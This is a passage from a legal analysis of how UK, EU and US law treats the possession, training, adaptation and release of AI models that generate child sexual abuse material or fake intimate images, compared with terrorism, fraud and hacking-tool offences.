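Purpose therefore matters under section 58, but only as part of an excuse. In *R v AY*, the accused had bomb-making manuals and a video about making a suicide vest, which he said he had gathered to help Somalis defend themselves against an invading army. The prosecutor wanted the judge to keep this explanation from the jury. The Court of Appeal refused, because people can hardly explain why they have a document without saying what they wanted it for. It gave the examples of a research student writing about guerrilla warfare and a bomb disposal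 expert training soldiers. Parliament has since added academic research and journalism to the section as reasonable excuses, along with having had no reason to believe that the record contained information likely to be useful to a terrorist.

Section 58 covers only information that is of practical use to a terrorist "rather than of general use to any person", in the Court of Appeal's words. A street map falls outside the offence, and the chatbot's answers in Case 2 probably do too, if a student or novelist could use them equally well. A saved answer that explained how to build a bomb could fall within it, whatever the user wanted it for.

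### Tools that honest people use

Fraud and hacking offences offer a closer comparison with AI models, because they apply to software and many of the tools have lawful uses.

Section 6 of the Fraud Act 2006 forbids possessing "any article for use in the course of or in connection with any fraud", but the prosecutor must prove that the accused intended the article for use in fraud. Without that requirement, the offence would be alarmingly wide, because nearly everyone has a computer that could be used in fraud. The accused need not have had a particular fraud in mind, and the intended user may be someone else. The explanatory notes in the Home Office's *Fraud Act 2006* (2006) say that the wording follows an older offence of going equipped to steal or cheat, for which courts already required intention. Section 6 also applies at home, which the older offence did not.

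Section 7 of the Act makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply an article intending it to be used in fraud, or knowing that it is "designed or adapted" for fraud. Wanting only the money is therefore no defence for a programmer who sells a tool made for generating other people's credit card numbers. The maximum sentence is ten years, twice that for possession.

Parliament was more cautious about criminalising hacking tools. Under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person may not make, adapt or supply a tool intending it to be used for hacking, or obtain one for that purpose. Obtaining a tool for one's own hacking became an offence only with the *Serious Crime Act 2015*. Possession alone is still not an offence under the section, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* guidance, because security specialists need the same programs to test whether their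 own systems are safe.

| What the accused had or did | State of mind the prosecutor must prove | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Had a prohibited firearm | Knowledge of having the thing, but not of what it was | 10 years |
| Had a blade (2026 offence) | Intention to use unlawful violence | 7 years |
| Had an article in circumstances suggesting terrorism | Knowledge of having it; the circumstances need only raise a reasonable suspicion about purpose | 15 years |
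| Had information useful to a terrorist | Knowledge of having it and of the kind of information | 15 years |
| Had an article for fraud | Intention that someone use it in fraud | 5 years |
| Made, adapted or supplied an article for fraud | Knowledge that it was designed or adapted for fraud, or intention that someone use it so | 10 years |
| Made, adapted, supplied or obtained a hacking tool | Intention that someone use it for hacking; for a supplier, belief that such use is likely is enough | 2 years |

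The supplier's part of the hacking offence is the most troublesome. A supplier who does not want to help hackers is still guilty if they believe that the tool "is likely to be used" for hacking. Each copy of a popular testing program will probably be used lawfully, but somebody will almost certainly misuse one, as with the ten million downloads of an image model. The wording does not make clear whether "likely" refers to the chance that a given copy is misused or the chance that any copy is. If it means any copy, then almost every popular security tool is unlawful to supply.

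The CPS tries to avoid that result by telling prosecutors to consider what the tool does, whether it is widely used for legitimate purposes, whether its maker developed it for crime, and how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it. A supplier who sends a tool to a vetted list of security professionals is in a better position than one who posts it openly. The supplier must believe misuse is likely, and suspecting it is not enough. These distinctions are sensible, but they are in guidance rather than the Act, so a researcher deciding whether to publish a tool has to trust prosecutors to follow them.

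The breadth was apparently deliberate. One contributor to the discussion under *Hacking tool guidance finally appears*, a post on the security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, wrote that the Home Office had wanted charges it could use against peripheral players in online crime. A legislature that copied section 3A for AI models would face a similar choice about how broadly to cover general-purpose models. If the offence required intention or a tool designed for abuse, the adapter in Case 1 would be guilty and the laboratory would not. If likely use were enough, the laboratory's liability would depend on whether the court looked at a single download or all downloads together.

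### Ashworth's objection

Andrew Ashworth, a criminal lawyer at Oxford, thinks that many possession offences are unfair. He is concerned with risk-based offences, which aim to prevent serious harm that the possessed item might later lead to. He devotes a chapter to them in his 2013 book *Positive Obligations in Criminal Law*, which Andrew Simester reviewed in 2014.

Part of Ashworth's case is that these offences fail the ordinary tests of criminal liability. Their act requirement is weak, and they also fall short on fault, since the men who mistook a stun gun for a torch had no reason to think they were breaking the law. Attempt also requires much more than possession. Even the Model Penal Code, which treats conduct as an attempt at an early stage, requires evidence of a criminal purpose, whereas a simple possession offence requires none.

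Ashworth also finds that the offences go beyond the proper limits of endangerment. A gun in a locked cabinet harms nobody until someone fires it, so the law punishes the owner for a choice that the owner or a thief has not yet made. This raises von Hirsch's problem of fair imputation.

Sentencing makes the unfairness worse. In the 1970s, courts often imposed moderate fines for possessing a prohibited gun, whereas the minimum sentence today is five years. A judge who knows only that somebody had a forbidden thing has little basis for deciding how much punishment they deserve. In a review, Simester is convinced by Ashworth's argument that nobody should go to prison without proof of fault. Ashworth does not accept that the public's need for protection changes this. He points out that people need protection from killers most of all, but nobody proposes to convict people of murder without proof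 of a guilty mind.

He makes two exceptions. A possession offence can be fair if the prosecutor must prove a further intent, such as an intent to use a knife in an attack. It can also be fair if it punishes a failure to safeguard a dangerous object, such as leaving a loaded gun where children play.

The exception for intent would allow most of the fraud and hacking offences, but its value depends on the quality of the evidence of intent. If a court infers an intention to commit fraud merely from a spreadsheet and a criminal record, it has in effect required proof only of possession. Ten Voorde raised this concern about preparation with ordinary objects.

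The exception for safeguarding is harder to reconcile with fair imputation, because the harm may still depend on a thief. It is defensible because a person who chooses to keep a dangerous thing takes on a duty to look after it, and leaving it unguarded breaches that duty whether or not anybody steals it. A company that left a dangerous unreleased model on an unprotected server might be liable on this basis. A laboratory that publishes its weights has not failed to guard them in the same sense, because it intended other people to have them.

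### A million harmless holders

The unfairness of a simple possession offence depends largely on what share of the people who possess the item intend to misuse it. In an invented example, a million people have a general-purpose image model on their computers, and 1,000 of them want to make fake intimate images. Another 1,250 people have a model whose only real use is making such images, and 1,000 of them intend to do so. The other 250 are researchers, journalists, and people who downloaded it out of curiosity and forgot about it.

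| | General-purpose model | Single-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| People who have it | 1,000,000 | 1,250 |
| Holders who intend harm | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Holders who intend no harm | 999,000 | 250 |
| Harmless holders as a share of all holders | 99.9% | 20% |

A ban on possessing either model would apply to 1,000 would-be abusers. But the ban on the general-purpose model would also criminalise 999,000 people who intend no harm, almost 4,000 times as many as the other ban would. Better estimates would hardly change this. Even with ten times as many abusers among the million, 99% of those breaking the law would intend no harm.

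Even the ban on the single-purpose model is troubling if it is meant to convict people who intend abuse, because an 80% chance that somebody has a criminal purpose falls far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The legislature would have to give the 250 people without such a purpose a defence, or justify the ban on some other ground, perhaps that they lose very little by deleting the model.

An offence modelled on section 57 would work better than a simple possession offence but could still convict many harmless people if applied to a general-purpose model. Suppose that suspicious circumstances exist for 800 of the 1,000 abusers and 1 in 200 of the harmless holders. There are so many harmless holders that 4,995 of them would come under suspicion, making up 86% of all suspects. If nine in ten of the harmless suspects could raise an innocent explanation that the prosecutor could not disprove,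 and none of the abusers could, the courts would convict 800 abusers and about 500 harmless people. With the single-purpose model, only one or two of the 250 harmless holders would come under suspicion.

The remaining option is an offence that requires proof of intent. It would let some abusers go free, but for a general-purpose model it is the only one of these offences that would not make many harmless people criminals or require them to explain why they have the model.

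### Possession as policing

No police force would arrest a million people for having a popular program. Officers would have to choose whom to arrest, and Dubber thinks the real function of possession offences is to give them that choice. He calls possession the new vagrancy. Police used vagrancy laws to remove people they considered undesirable until courts began to strike those laws down. Possession offences are just as easy to apply, carry far heavier sentences and have largely survived constitutional challenge.

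Possession offences also suit the way police work. An officer who searches someone for a gun may find drugs instead, and one looking for evidence of a burglary may find only stolen property. In one New York case, a man escaped conviction for several burglaries but received 25 years to life for possessing the stolen property.

Dubber's figures show that possession charges rarely go to trial. Police in New York State made 106,565 arrests for possession offences in 1998, nearly 18% of all arrests. About 31% of the people arrested went to prison or jail, but only 295 cases ended in a verdict by a judge or jury, and 129 of those verdicts were acquittals. People who go to trial probably have better defences than people who plead guilty, so this 44% acquittal rate doesn't show that 44% of all the suspects were innocent. Still, possession may seem easy to prove partly because most defendants never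 make the prosecutor prove it.

These figures come from one state at the height of its drug war, and Dubber writes as a fierce critic of that war. Police also cannot detect an AI model by patting someone down, but they routinely search phones and laptops while investigating other crimes. If possessing a common model were an offence, they could add the charge whenever the original case looked weak, and the people charged would be those they already suspected of something else.

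### What can be said for possession offences

Governments defend possession offences mainly as a way to act early. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill (Eleventh sitting) Debate* (2025), a committee debate on the bill that became the 2026 Act, a speaker used this argument for banning the electronic devices that thieves use to steal cars. Police who find someone with a signal jammer in a car park at night could act before a car is stolen. As the speaker explained, the accused has only an evidential burden, as under section 57. Auto Express wrongly reported that people with such devices would have to "prove" they did not intend or suspect criminal use.

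Ashworth and Ferzan could reply that the police can stop somebody without punishing them, for example by taking the device away. Dubber describes American laws under which officials destroy things that are dangerous in themselves but may release a car or a boat that someone merely used for crime. Confiscation works less well for software, because the owner may have another copy or can download one in minutes. That strengthens the case for arresting someone who has a criminal purpose, but it does not show that everyone with the software has one.

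Ease of proof is a more doubtful advantage. People seldom write down their intentions, so a prosecutor who has to prove intent will lose some cases against guilty people. A simple possession offence makes conviction easier by not requiring proof of harmful intent, which is usually what makes the accused blameworthy. This is tolerable only if nearly everyone who possesses the thing intends harm, or if the law has a good reason to forbid it even to people who don't.

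A ban on possession is easiest to justify for objects with no good use. The UK's new offences on AI tools made for generating CSAM rest on this idea, and people who give up such a tool lose nothing that the law should protect. But few objects have no good use. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also bans SIM farms, devices that hold many SIM cards and let fraudsters send scam messages in bulk. Some businesses have honest reasons to use several SIM cards in one device, so the Home Office's *Possession and supply of SIM farms* guidance has to cover legitimate uses. In mid-2026, the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* summary still listed the measures on SIM farms and car-theft devices among those awaiting further steps.

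Even a ban on possessing something with no good use can be unfair to people who do not know what they have. Someone who knows that a program exists only for abuse, and could easily delete it, has little reason to complain if punished for keeping it, but someone who reasonably mistook it for an ordinary image editor has as good a complaint as the men with the torch.

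## Training: when making a model is itself unlawful

Anyone who has an abusive model either made it or got it, directly or indirectly, from its maker. For a long time, UK law punished people for the images, but the model itself was legal and no offence was aimed at its maker. In 2026 the UK and the European Union both passed laws that apply to people who build such models or bring them to market.

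A developer can do wrong during training in three ways. It can hold data that is illegal for anyone to possess. It can train a model for an unlawful purpose, as the adapter in Case 1 does. Or it can have a lawful purpose but foresee that some people will misuse the result. The first two are fairly easy to condemn, but the third is harder because every general-purpose model carries that risk. The new laws differ most in how they deal with foreseeable misuse.

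### Unlawful training data

Developers often collect billions of training images, using software to copy them from public websites. Nobody looks at most of these images, so they can include CSAM. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who has campaigned for laws on AI-generated CSAM since 2023, said that Stanford University researchers had found CSAM in datasets that the makers of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, used to train it (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

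In England it is a crime to make or possess an indecent image of a child, and courts have held that downloading a copy counts as making one. A developer could therefore commit the offence while collecting data, before training begins. But in *R v Smith; R v Jayson* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that making an image requires a deliberate act and knowledge that the image was, or was likely to be, an indecent image of a child. A person charged with possession has a defence if they had not seen the image and had no cause to suspect what it was.

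Parliament wrote these rules with individual collectors in mind, and they fit a huge dataset badly. Suppose a laboratory downloads a billion images, of which 10,000 are unlawful, and its filter removes all but 100 of the unlawful ones. The laboratory can be practically certain that it still has some unlawful images, but the chance that any particular image is one of them is about one in ten million. A prosecutor who had to prove that the laboratory knew a given image was likely to be unlawful would probably fail.

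This changes once researchers have reported CSAM in a named dataset. A laboratory that then keeps an unchecked copy has cause to suspect that the copy contains CSAM. It also has no good reason to take that risk, which would matter on Ferzan's account.

A prosecutor might argue that the trained model is itself an unlawful image. The Protection of Children Act 1978 treats stored data as a photograph if it can be converted into one, and models sometimes memorise and reproduce images from their training data. The Home Office doesn't seem to accept this argument. Its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* described models that offenders had optimised for CSAM as "not currently illegal", which is why it wanted a new offence.

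### Why clean data is not enough

Removing unlawful images from the training data keeps a developer from breaking the law on possession and from making further use of pictures of abused children, but a model trained only on lawful pictures may still produce an unlawful one. Image models learn general features and combine them, so a model can draw an astronaut riding a horse without having seen such a picture.

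The same intimate image can be lawful or unlawful depending on whether the person in it consented. Consent is not visible in the image, so even a perfect filter would not solve the problem. Text models raise a similar difficulty. The facts that the chatbot supplied in Case 2 are lawful to publish, and a developer who removed every fact that might help an attacker would have a useless chatbot.

An adapter can also add back what the developer left out of the training data. Data cleaning may make unlawful output rarer or less convincing, and the EU's new rules mention it as one of several possible safeguards. But a legislature could not sensibly treat clean data as proof that a model is safe, or unlawful output as proof that the training data was illegal.

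### Section 46A: made or adapted for abuse

The UK's offence on tools for making CSAM depends mainly on what the tool was built for. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds the offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 as section 46A, which applies in England and Wales. Scotland and Northern Ireland have equivalent offences.

A person commits the offence by making or adapting a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of", CSAM. Possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing is also an offence. "Thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form. The government added services late in the bill's passage, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, welcomed the change because much modern AI runs in the cloud, according to Hansard's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026). Because the offence covers "facilitating" and "information", it could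 extend to a dataset assembled for training an abusive model, even if nobody had trained the model yet.

Section 46A has no express fault element for the maker. The words "for use" suggest that the prosecutor must prove the maker's purpose, and English courts usually presume that Parliament does not mean to convict people of serious crimes without a guilty mind. Section 66I, which the same Act created for fake intimate images, contains an explicit test of what a reasonable person would think. Section 46A has no such test, which is a further reason to look at what the maker actually intended.

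The rule for possessors and suppliers is harsher. The prosecutor must show what the thing was made for, and the accused must then prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect it. Someone who received it without asking has another defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Someone who mistakes an abusive program for an ordinary image editor can therefore escape conviction, unlike the men who mistook a stun gun for a torch, but bears the burden of proof. Unlike section 118, which applies to some terrorism offences, this section does not reduce that burden to an evidential one, although a court could try to interpret it that way to protect the right to a fair trial.

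The maximum sentence is five years in prison. If a company commits the offence, a director or manager who consented to or connived at it is guilty too. Section 46A applies to British citizens and companies abroad, so a British company could not avoid it by training the model in another country.

The Home Office promised in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", because it is for offenders who optimise models to create CSAM. This is probably true of ordinary laboratories, but it is too broad as a statement of law. The Act applies to anyone who "makes" such a model, including a developer who trains one from scratch for that purpose.

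The offence was not yet in force in late August 2026, when the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked section 72 as prospective, with no start date. Ministers choose the start date for most of the Act. Until section 72 starts, making or possessing such a model is not an offence under section 46A.

### The general-purpose gap

Kidron thought the offence was too narrow to affect most companies whose models produce CSAM. She pointed to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and to an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that people had used it to make at least 23,000 sexualised images featuring children. It was clear that something had gone badly wrong, even without proof that xAI had built Grok for that purpose. In Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Clement-Jones likewise complained that the bill "remains silent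 on general-purpose models".

Kidron proposed a duty instead of a wider crime. Every provider of an online service would have had to assess the risk that people would use it to create CSAM. A provider that found a risk would have had two working days to report it and 14 days to agree on steps to reduce it. A provider that refused could have faced a penalty of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. The government had already agreed to let companies test their models for this risk without committing an offence, but she objected that this was "permission, not obligation".

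Kidron said the government had called such duties an "unmanageable and unnecessary" burden. She was right that a company can fairly be expected to check what it sells, and a large laboratory can easily afford to. The reporting rule was weaker because it had no threshold. Almost every general-purpose image model carries some risk, so nearly every provider would have had to send a report, leaving officials to find the dangerous models among them. The Lords rejected the amendment by 145 votes to 121, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

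### Section 66I: what a reasonable person would think

The UK's other new offence covers tools for making fake intimate images, often called nudification tools. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* added it to the Sexual Offences Act as section 66I, and it has been in force since 29 June 2026.

The offence concerns "purported intimate images", which are fake pictures that look like real intimate photographs or films of an adult. A person commits it by making or adapting a tool for generating them, or by supplying or offering such a tool. The tool qualifies if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the accused made or supplied it for that use. The prosecutor does not have to prove that this was the maker's own purpose.

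Suppose a company sells an app for trying on clothes, and the app also removes them. Even if the founder sincerely thinks of it as a fashion product, a jury could convict after looking at the advertisements, the buttons on the screen, the prices and what most customers do with it. This makes it hard for a seller to escape liability by giving the app a harmless label, but it also means that the founder could go to prison for being unreasonable rather than malicious. The Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *Sixth Supplementary ECHR memorandum* (2026) describes the offence as one of strict liability, meaning that the prosecutor need not prove a guilty mind. Ashworth's objection to imprisoning people without proof of fault applies here, although the reasonable-person test weakens it somewhat.

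The accused has a defence if they prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the thing to make such images without consent. An operator that filters prompts but ignores complaints from victims may still be guilty, because it has taken only some reasonable steps.

The government accepts that this is a reverse burden. The Home Office and Ministry of Justice argue that the accused knows what precautions they took and can easily show them, while a prosecutor would often be unable to prove that precautions were missing. That is a good reason to make a company produce its records, but a weaker reason to make it prove its case, because an evidential burden would also bring the records into court and let the prosecutor try to show they were inadequate. Under a full reverse burden, a company loses if the evidence about its precautions is evenly balanced.

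Consent is relevant only to the defence. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) explains on the government's behalf that the offence covers every generator of intimate images, including those used with the consent of the person shown. The ministers wanted to reach the individuals and companies that design, supply and profit from the tools rather than their users, which helps explain why section 66I does not cover possession.

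The maximum sentence is three years. The rules for company directors and for British companies abroad match those in section 46A. A person sentenced to at least 12 months in prison for either offence can also become subject to the notification rules for sex offenders.

The offence depends heavily on circumstances, so police and companies need to know which ones count. The Home Office issued guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on 15 October, three and a half months after the offence took effect. The guidance is non-statutory, so a court can read the section differently.

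### The EU ban: foreseeable output and missing safeguards

The European Union chose to regulate the finished product. Its AI Act already banned a short list of practices, and an amending regulation added two more, effective 2 December 2026. One ban covers realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not given explicit consent, and the other covers CSAM. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text.

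The bans apply to providers and deployers. A provider is, roughly, a developer, adapter or operator that puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system.

A provider breaks the rules by offering a system whose intended purpose is to produce the forbidden material. A provider with a different purpose can also break them, but only if three conditions hold:

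- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make the forbidden output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible.
- People can get that output without significant technical modification.
- The provider has not put in place reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the output reliably and to correct misuse that it observes or hears about.

The word "reproducible" should protect a provider whose system produces one freak image that nobody can obtain again. If testers can repeatedly get the same kind of result, the provider must show that its safeguards are good enough, or at least expect the regulator to ask about them.

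Recital 12, part of the explanatory introduction to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), clarifies that the ban does not prohibit developing the capability. A laboratory can train a model that can produce such images, study it and delete it without breaking the ban. The provider's liability begins when it puts a system on the market or into service. This is the greatest difference from the UK offences, which a maker can commit without releasing the model.

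The recital makes providers responsible for safeguards. Besides data cleaning, it lists refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, restrictions on use, abuse detection, and ways for people to report misuse. Safeguards should match the state of the art and suit the system. A provider that controls its system through a website can monitor misuse and respond to it. For an open release, the regulator should consider how the system was distributed when deciding what corrections are reasonable.

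The standard the safeguards must meet is less clear. The article requires them to "reliably prevent" the output, but under the recital it can be enough to "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Even a filter that stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts would let through 1,000 of a million. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, and courts have not had time to interpret this article.

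Deployers are liable only if they use a system to make the forbidden material. If an advertising agency uses an image generator with weak safeguards for a swimwear campaign and accidentally gets a nude picture of a real model, the agency has not broken the ban, although the provider may have. If an employee deliberately gets around a good filter to make such a picture, that is prohibited use, even though the provider did nothing wrong.

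Many private users fall outside these rules because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The user in Case 1, who uses AI at home to make a fake image of a colleague, is probably one of them, so his conduct is left to national criminal law.

The maximum fine for a banned practice under the AI Act is €35 million or, for a company with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 7% of that turnover. The ban does not prevent criminal prosecution for the same conduct, but countries must respect the rule against trying or punishing someone twice.

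Duff and Marshall would see this as punishment for breaking a rule rather than for a stranger's crime. But their example was a fixed alcohol limit, which a driver can check in advance, whereas a provider required to have "adequate" safeguards may find out whether it had them only after an investigation.

| | Section 46A | Section 66I | EU ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | CSAM | Fake intimate images of adults | CSAM, and realistic intimate material made without consent |
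| Conduct | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering a tool | Making, adapting, supplying or offering a tool | Putting a system on the market or into service; using it for the forbidden purpose |
| Test | Whether somebody made or adapted the tool for that use | Whether a reasonable person would think it was for that use | Intended purpose, or foreseeable and reproducible output without adequate safeguards |
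| Fault | Probably purpose, for a maker; possessors and suppliers must disprove knowledge and cause to suspect | None beyond the reasonable-person test | Purpose, or inadequate safeguards; for deployers, purpose |
| Reverse burden | On innocent ignorance and unrequested receipt | On having taken all reasonable steps | None in the text of the ban |
| Maximum penalty | 5 years in prison | 3 years in prison | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
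| In force | Not by late August 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

### Intention and free speech in American states

Texas sets a much higher threshold for liability. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (HB 149), which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM or unlawful sexual deepfakes. It also forbids developing or deploying a system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage people to harm themselves or others or to commit crimes.

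The penalties are civil, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case, after giving the developer 60 days to correct the problem. A violation that the developer cannot correct carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000. A developer is not liable merely because someone else used its system in a prohibited way.

These rules give general-purpose developers considerable certainty. The company in Case 2 would face little risk under them, since nobody there aimed to encourage violence. But a "sole intent" requirement is also easy to avoid. An adapter could sell a program that both undresses strangers and restores old family photographs, and argue that abuse was only one of its purposes. That argument would not be enough under section 66I, because the forbidden use need not be the only or even the main one.

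Minnesota has gone in the other direction with a broad law against nudification tools, which Musk has challenged in court. Masnick and Moody, in *nudification*, a collection of posts on the technology blog Techdirt, report that a judge ruled against him in September 2026 and faulted him for waiting almost three months to sue. That delay has little bearing on whether the law is constitutional.

Masnick and Moody think the state had good reason to act but wrote the law badly. The law counts the inner thigh as an intimate part and applies even if the person in the image consented. American courts protect speech strongly, so a law that covers harmless images may be struck down. The criticism over consent also applies in part to section 66I, which covers tools for consensual images but gives their makers a defence. The EU ban is less open to these criticisms because it lists the body parts it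 covers and excludes images made with explicit consent.

### Three kinds of model

Both UK and EU rules prohibit models built for abuse. In the UK, section 46A covers people who make models for generating CSAM, and section 66I covers people who make models for generating fake intimate images of adults. The EU ban applies to either kind of model once a provider offers it, because of its intended purpose. Safeguards are irrelevant for these models, since a provider who offers a model for abuse is not taking reasonable steps to prevent that abuse.

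EU and English law differ on models for lawful adult content. In the EU, a company can offer a model that creates sexual images of consenting performers if it has a reliable way to collect and demonstrate each person's consent, and adequate safeguards against CSAM and other misuse. In England, the same company has probably made a generator of purported intimate images, and it must prove that it took all reasonable steps to keep out people who had not consented. A careful company could satisfy either rule, but in England it would lose a doubtful case.

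A model that produces only invented adults depicts no identifiable person, so it falls outside the EU's ban on intimate material and probably outside section 66I. The EU's separate ban on CSAM still applies, and the provider would need safeguards if the model could foreseeably produce CSAM. Section 46A would not apply to the maker merely because somebody might misuse the model.

| | Section 46A | Section 66I | EU ban |
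|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Outside, unless its maker had that purpose | Usually outside, but features and marketing can bring it in | Lawful with adequate safeguards |
| Adult-content model using real people | Outside, unless its maker had that purpose | Probably inside; the maker must prove all reasonable steps | Lawful with reliable consent and adequate safeguards |
| Model built for abuse | Inside, if it is for CSAM | Inside, if it is for images of adults | Banned |

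A laboratory that carelessly releases a general-purpose image model able to produce CSAM is outside section 46A, because it did not make the model for that purpose. Section 66I has an objective test, so a laboratory whose product looks like a tool for undressing adults could be guilty whatever it intended. English law therefore requires more proof of purpose for CSAM, the graver harm. The EU avoids this inconsistency by applying the same test of safeguards to both harms.

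The apparent purpose of a general-purpose model can also change after launch. If an operator learns that customers use one editing feature mostly to undress strangers and keeps selling it unchanged, a reasonable person may conclude that the operator now supplies it for that use. The operator's original purpose in training the model would be only one of the circumstances to consider.

### The laboratory and the adapter in Case 1

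The laboratory in Case 1 would probably not be guilty of either UK offence. Section 46A does not apply because the laboratory did not make the model for producing CSAM. Under section 66I, the model's many lawful uses would count heavily in the laboratory's favour, unless it had advertised the model for making nude images or given it an obvious feature for doing so. If a jury found that the model was for making such images, the laboratory would need to prove that it had taken all reasonable steps, and a prosecutor might ask whether withholding the weights was one of them.

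The laboratory's position under the EU ban depends on two arguments that courts have not settled. First, the laboratory could argue that it released a model, while the ban concerns AI systems. The AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system only when something is added, such as a user interface. But recital 12 mentions open-source releases, so a laboratory that supplied working software with the weights could not use this argument.

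The laboratory's other argument is that its model could not produce the fake images until the adapter changed it, so the output required a significant technical modification and the laboratory is not responsible. A regulator might reply that tuning is hardly significant when Hawkins and colleagues could find almost 35,000 variants intended to depict real people. The laboratory's better answer is that "significant" describes how much the tuning changes the model, however many people can do it. The text supports either reading. The regulator's reading would make open developers responsible for much of what adapters do, which is hard to reconcile with the recital's allowance for open releases.

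The adapter's liability is much clearer. Tuning the model to make sexual images of real people counts as adapting a thing for use as a generator, so the offence under section 66I is complete before anyone downloads the result. Offering the model for download is a further offence. An adapter who finished the work before 29 June 2026 cannot be guilty of adapting the model, but commits an offence by continuing to supply it now.

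The EU's AI Act would ban the same version because of its intended purpose if the person who adapted it put it on the market as a system. A hobbyist who gave it away might object that the Act covers only supply in the course of a commercial activity. Charging nothing does not settle the question, because the Act also covers free products, but an amateur with no business would have a reasonable argument. Criminal law suits such a person better than a fine designed for companies.

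Section 66I also treats two kinds of user differently. A user who tunes a model at home to make fake images of his colleague has adapted a generator, and could go to prison for that before he makes any image. Another user who downloads that tuned model for the same purpose commits no offence under the section, unless a court reads "makes" broadly enough to include downloading a copy, as courts have done for indecent images of children. A court would have good reason to refuse, because ministers aimed to reach makers and suppliers rather than users.

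## Releasing and holding model weights

The user in Case 1 can download the tuned model only because a laboratory released the original weights and an adapter uploaded a modified version. Both are suppliers, and criminal courts have long experience with suppliers. But someone who releases a model never runs out of copies, cannot refuse a particular user and cannot take back copies that have been downloaded.

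Stability AI had retired every version of its Stable Diffusion image models at issue in a copyright suit by December 2025, according to the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). In the main judgment a month earlier, the judge had found that people in the UK had downloaded some of those versions many times, perhaps millions. Retiring a model can stop new downloads from the company's own page, but it doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded.

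A developer can't change downloaded copies of its model or see what people do with them, so a court has to judge a release mainly by what the developer knew and did beforehand. But leaving the files online is a continuing choice. If a developer learns in March that people who adapt its model mostly use it for abuse, and doesn't take the files down, the downloads in April are harder to excuse than the ones in February.

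### Evidence of misuse

In their study of downloadable model variants, Hawkins and colleagues found that a small group of people who adapted models served a very large number of users. On Civitai, which hosted most of the variants, the 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" came from 2,804 accounts. About half of these accounts had uploaded one model each, and one had uploaded 975. On average, there were more than 5,000 downloads per uploader.

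The researchers also hand-labelled 15,349 of the more popular variants of two open model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They judged that 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants were meant to depict an identifiable person. Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux, the newer family, was released, and reached almost 2,400 a month by December.

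The jump suggests that a better model can increase misuse even when similar models are already available, although developers often argue that one more open release makes little difference in that case. Some of the jump may reflect the site's growth, and some uploaders would probably have carried on with older models if the better one had not been released. The data end in December 2024, and the market may look different now because Civitai announced in May 2025 that it would stop hosting models of real people.

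The best-known CSAM counts come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and works to have it removed. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Videos had increased even faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, according to the IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026).

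The trend is less steady than it appears from these numbers. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) counts 8,029 images and videos in total for 2025, only 14% more than in 2024. If IWF counted the same way throughout, the number of images must have fallen by about a third in 2025 before rising again. The counts also depend on where analysts look, and legislators cannot use a total of images found online to work out how many of them people would have made without open models. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, writes that many of these images come from open models whose training data included real abuse images, but doesn't say what share.

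### Release as help with a crime

The UK offences on abusive generators depend on the purpose for which someone made or supplied the tool. The Serious Crime Act 2007 contains broader offences, which apply in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to anyone who does something capable of encouraging or assisting a crime, even if the crime never happens. The maximum sentence is generally the same as for the crime itself.

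| Section | What the helper must have in mind | Example based on Case 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | Intention to encourage or assist a crime | An adapter who wants people to make fake intimate images of a celebrity |
| 45 | Belief that somebody will commit the crime and that the act will help | An adapter who only wants tips from users but has no doubt what they will do |
| 46 | Belief that somebody will commit at least one of several crimes, without knowing which, and that the act will help | A laboratory that expects people to use its model for fraud, CSAM or fake intimate images |

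Section 44 does not apply to a laboratory that merely foresees misuse, because under the Act foreseeability alone does not amount to intention. Sections 45 and 46 pose a greater risk to the laboratory, but they require belief that a crime *will* happen, not just that it might. In *R v Hall* (1985), a case about stolen goods, the Court of Appeal described belief as the state of mind of someone who is not certain but sees no other reasonable conclusion.

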